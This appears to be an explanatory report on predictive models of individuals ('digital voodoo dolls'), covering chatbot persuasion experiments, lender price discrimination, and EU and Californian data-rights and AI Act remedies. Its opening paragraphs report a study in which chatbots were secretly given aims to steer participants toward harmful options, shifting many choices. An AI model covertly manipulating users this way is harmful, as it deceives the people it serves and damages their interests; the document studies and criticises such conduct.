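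In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots the hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. The 233 participants rated four options, one best for them and three harmful, in an invented situation such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. They then talked to a chatbot and rated the options again. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot was secretly promoting one, and in 12.8% when it was neutral. For purchases the rates were about 60% and 30%, although the paper's abstract and results section differ somewhat on these figures.

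All the chatbots in this experiment, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so the difference between them came from the hidden aim. Adding a list of established manipulation tactics hardly increased the harm. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a harmful hidden aim likewise doubled the odds that a person would move towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. A chatbot can evidently manipulate people without an especially good model of them, so manipulation is a wider problem than digital voodoo dolls.

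### Control over options, prices and access

Slavkovik and colleagues worry mostly about institutions that decide what a person can have. The experiments on persuasion provide little evidence about this, because their chatbots could not raise a price, remove an option or refuse a service. Sabour and colleagues came closest to testing this, but their participants saw all four options throughout and spent no money. The longest series of conversations in these experiments lasted five days, whereas a bank or platform may deal with someone for decades and learn from each response.

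An institution that controls the options can use a prediction without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the invented lender has no costs and can charge a fee of €100 or €50 for the same loan. A visitor with none of the three features would accept the €100 fee with probability 0.12 and the €50 fee with probability 0.40. The lender can expect €12 from the first offer and €20 from the second, so it offers him the €50 fee. The woman with all three features would accept the €100 fee with probability 0.82 and the €50 fee with probability 0.95. The lender can expect €82 from the higher fee and €47.50 from the lower one, so it offers her the €100 fee.

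The lender has used the model to double her price without influencing how she decides. The model doesn't have to be very accurate. If her real probability of accepting the higher fee were 0.60, the lender would still expect €60 from it and make the same offer. The modest accuracy of today's predictions is therefore less reassuring about prices than about persuasion. A lender can profit from a model that is right on average, even though its mistakes cost individual customers money.

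Even here, the lender's power comes only partly from what it knows about the woman. If a competitor charges everyone €60 and she knows about it, the lender has to lower its fee or lose her. If every lender uses a similar model, or she needs the money tonight and has no time to compare, the lender can use the same prediction to charge her the full €100.

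## Whether people can regain control over models of themselves

Slavkovik and colleagues want people to be able to hold the makers of digital voodoo dolls to account. They define "algorithmic accountability" as a relationship in which whoever runs an algorithm must explain or justify it to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can set requirements and impose sanctions. They see little chance of such accountability for the doll itself, because an institution can make a new one whenever it has the data. They therefore look for indirect control over the data, either through law or "netizen disobedience", their name for technical measures that make a person's traces less useful.

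An institution that uses a doll obtains data, draws an inference and then acts on it. For the invented lender, the data are three facts about the woman, the inference is her probability of 0.82, and the action is putting the costly loan at the top of her screen. A remedy for one of these steps may leave the other two unchanged.

### Rights over data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the four rights that Slavkovik and colleagues consider most relevant. California has since added rights of its own.

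| Right | What a person can demand | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 16 | correction of inaccurate data | data |
| GDPR Article 17 | erasure of data | data |
| GDPR Article 21 | an end to some processing, including profiling for direct marketing | data and inference |
| GDPR Article 22 | no significant decision by automated processing alone, with exceptions | use |
| California's right to correct | correction of inaccurate data | data |
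| California's Delete Act | deletion by all registered data brokers, through one request | data |

Slavkovik and colleagues found all four GDPR rights in Brazil's data protection law, and all but the right to correction in the California Consumer Privacy Act. This overstated the protections in California's original Act, which let people stop the sale of their data but had no general rule on automated decisions. California's right to correction took effect in 2023. Californians have been able to send data brokers a single deletion request since January 2026, and brokers have had to process these requests since August.

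A right to correct does not help the woman who searched for loans on her brother's behalf, because the record of her search is accurate. A right to delete could help more. If the lender buys the record from a broker and the broker deletes it, her probability falls from 0.82 to 0.5. But the lender can still see what phone she uses and when she visits, and its own trackers may pick up her next search.

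Article 21 may be the most useful of these rights for resisting steering. A person can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must then stop profiling her for that purpose. But she would have to know that the lender was profiling her, and a court might not regard the order in which a website lists loans as direct marketing.

Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge similar limits. People can't ask a company to delete data they don't know it has, and companies can copy data faster than anyone can get the copies deleted. Legal protection stops at borders, but an institution in one country can model people in another. They also think that, even where a law applies, there are more violations than any one country can investigate.

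They also call for consent forms that separate permission to use data for a service from permission to sell it, copy it or derive hidden representations of people from it. A shopper could then give her address for a delivery without letting the shop estimate her income from it. This would go further than erasure because it would prevent the inference. It would not affect the weights in the lender's model, which the lender learned from the data of other people who may have agreed to all these uses.

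Removing a person's data from a model that has already learned from it is a separate problem. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten large AI developers changed their practices after the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, examined them. But the regulator accepts that it is still unclear how people can get their details out of a trained model, according to Heaton (2026) in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* Even if this problem were solved, the predictive model of the invented borrower would hardly change.

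European data rights may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under one amendment, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not always have counted as personal. This matters for dolls because, as Slavkovik and colleagues point out, companies already trade supposedly anonymous location data more freely, even when it is easy to link to a person. The member states rejected the change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, so the GDPR amendments were still proposals. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the member states' position as a simplification of the rules, but the privacy campaign group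 noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that their text creates "massive loopholes for AI".

### Rights over inferences

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended the GDPR from stored facts to scores, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. The agency assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group did. Institutions make digital voodoo dolls in the same way. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that, under the ruling, such scoring is profiling, and a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 even if a different company makes the final decision. The ruling applies where a bank relies heavily on the score, so a credit agency can't always avoid responsibility by pointing out that the bank refused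 the loan.

In February 2025 the court ruled on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interests against hers.

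From an explanation of that kind, the invented borrower would learn that her probability would have been 0.5 without the loan searches. But the right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused contract can meet that test, whereas the order of two loans on a screen may not. These rulings therefore help people more against unfair refusals than against manipulation.

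Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a broader remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Before drawing a high-risk inference, a company would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could later challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. The woman, for example, could challenge what the lender concluded from her search.

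It would be less effective against a company with a good model. The lender could show that about 82 of every 100 visitors with her score take the loan, and her refusal would not disprove that. She would have to argue that inferring financial need from midnight browsing is unacceptable, and people disagree about what is acceptable. The company also chooses how to describe its purpose. "Showing customers the most relevant products" sounds harmless, even if the most relevant product is the one she is least able to resist.

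### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of a model even when the data are lawful and the inference is correct. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission concludes from the size of the fines that courts and regulators should interpret the bans narrowly.

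Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission's examples include a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. The ban is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because it can apply when nobody intended the manipulation, and when the person knows about the influence but can't resist it. However, it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

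Proving that the order of the loans changed one person's decision would be hard. In the earlier example, the order made almost no difference to the woman, who would very probably have taken the costly loan anyway. The case is stronger for a visitor more affected by the order, but a regulator would need evidence from the lender's own experiments on many visitors.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include a program similar to the invented lender's, which targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are in a dire financial situation. The ban may also cover temporary difficulties, such as unemployment or too much debt.

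Loneliness is not on the list because, the Commission reasons, anyone can be lonely, so it is not a specific social or economic situation. Exploiting it may still break the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a). More generally, the Commission says that "specific" refers to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, not to a characteristic unique to one individual. A doll can therefore identify a weakness that this provision does not cover. If a platform learns that a particular man keeps scrolling on lonely evenings, a complaint would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and show that the platform's methods impaired his decisions and were likely to harm him significantly.

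The European Parliament's June 2023 draft had proposed a wider ban that also covered a person's "known or predicted personality traits" (quoted in Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, 2023), but the final article omits those words. Franklin and colleagues wanted to protect all psychological traits, including suggestibility and "nudgeability", meaning how strongly the arrangement of options affects someone's choices. Nudgeability is what a manipulator most needs to know, but protecting it would be difficult because almost every advertiser tries to find people who respond to advertising.

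The Commission also says that Article 5(1)(b) does not apply when companies target people by broad characteristics such as the make and model of their phone, but it treats postcodes differently when they closely correlate with a protected characteristic. It is unclear how this distinction would apply to a model that combines many weak clues, none of which reveals financial trouble by itself. A model as simple as the invented lender's might not even count as an AI system.

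Article 5(1)(c) bans some forms of social scoring by public bodies and private companies. The score must evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It must also lead to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Commission gives the example of a life insurer that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. A doll made from a single visit might fall outside this ban, since the Commission says a one-time rating from one context is not enough.

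Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if it uses relevant financial information and follows consumer law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers by their income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and forbids them to use data from social networks. But those rules concern whether someone can repay, while the invented lender predicts whether she will accept, so it could follow the directive when it approves the loan and still use her browsing to decide which loan to promote. Charging her €100 for a loan that others get for €50 is riskier for the lender, because the Commission mentions "exploitative and unfair differential pricing" as a practice that could take targeted advertising outside what it considers safe.

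The Digital Omnibus has already changed the AI Act through a separate amendment that took effect in July 2026. The amendment left these three bans in force but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. *The National Law Review* reported that the first of these duties will now apply from December 2027.

### Hiding and falsifying traces

Because many people have no such laws to rely on, Slavkovik and colleagues also suggest ways people can protect themselves. Ad and tracker blockers reduce the traces people leave. Obfuscation tools could reword what someone types or mix invented behaviour with real behaviour. People could also spread their activity over several aliases. The most ambitious suggestion is a program that finds the smallest change to someone's traces, such as buying a certain book, that would make her look different to a model. Slavkovik and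 colleagues admit that some of this is close to illegal and would require sophisticated reverse engineering.

Suppose the invented lender puts the costly loan first for every visitor whose probability is above 0.6. The woman starts with a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. If she hides her late-night browsing, the score falls by 1.2 to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57, so she sees the cheaper loan first. If she hides her phone type instead, the score falls by only 0.8 to 0.7 and the probability to 0.67, so she still sees the costly loan first. She needs to know the weights and the cut-off to choose which one to hide.

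Random obfuscation, in which a browser sends out invented searches to confuse trackers, could make things worse. A man who visits at night on a cheap phone but has not searched for loans has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. If one of his browser's invented searches is for a loan, his score rises to 1.5, the same as the woman's, and the costly loan moves to the top.

People could discover more by comparing their experiences. Slavkovik and colleagues recommend public records of bad experiences, such as the AI Incident Database, because one user can't see how a program treats others. Eight volunteers, one for each combination of the lender's three features, could compare their screens and find that the costly loan comes first only for people who both browse at night and have searched for loans. They would also learn that hiding the phone type makes no difference at this cut-off. Comparing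 every combination becomes impractical with thousands of features. Slavkovik and colleagues also note that nobody has a clear duty to investigate the experiences recorded.

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences About Individuals* (2017), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues identified which of a person's Facebook Likes had led a model to infer a trait, then calculated how many the person would have to hide to prevent the inference. Usually a small share was enough, and wrong inferences were easier to prevent than correct ones. Selective hiding may therefore do less for people whose real weaknesses a model has found, who are at greater risk of manipulation, than for people it misjudges.

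The experiment also showed that a company could resist by making a simple change to its model, which forced users to hide far more Likes to get the same effect. Facebook has changed a great deal since then, so the exact numbers matter less than a company's ability to decide how difficult its model is to hide from.

The later paper *Harpo* (Zhang, Psounis and colleagues, 2022) describes a browser tool that falsifies advertisers' profiles by adding visits to pages chosen by a learning algorithm. More than 40% of the interest categories it triggered were incorrect, and advertisers' bids to reach the simulated users rose about sixfold. The researchers counted the higher bids as a success because they showed that the tool had distorted the profiles. For a real person, the higher bids might also be a drawback, since advertisers evidently considered the false profile more worth targeting than the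 true one.

### Assistants with editable memories

Unlike the invented lender, AI assistants that remember their users can give them some control over those memories. OpenAI introduced a memory for ChatGPT in 2024, with a list of saved facts that users could read and delete. In 2025 it also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations beyond that list. Slavkovik and colleagues mention an older term, "open user modelling", for letting people change or choose a system's model of them.

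An editable memory would let the woman make a correction that the lender's records have no place for. If the assistant had saved that she was looking for a loan, she could delete the entry or explain that the loan was for her brother. That would partly address the complaint about errors that nobody can find, but it would not show her what the company had inferred from her wording, when she wrote or the questions she kept returning to. In the virtual-reality headset experiment, participants could not have corrected the chatbot's reading of their heartbeat, because at first they did not know that the chatbot had this information.

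Such inferences matter more when the company that runs the assistant also sells advertising. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) examines advertising that uses large language models and AI agents. It finds that companies may combine conversations with behavioural data and other signals to infer things that a person never disclosed and would not reasonably expect them to infer. The ICO says that companies need to understand which inferences influence the advertisements they select, and that people need to understand how their prompts, earlier interactions and inferred interests may affect what they see. Both points apply existing law, since the report concludes that the technology creates no new set of data protection requirements.

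Deleting a memory therefore gives a person control over an inference only if the company also deletes what it derived from that memory and stops its advertising partners from using it. The ICO says greater automation should help companies pass on people's choices, including withdrawal of consent, through the whole advertising supply chain. If a company let the woman delete "probably short of money" from its model of her, it would have to pass that deletion on to its partners, who could still draw the same conclusion from her next conversation.
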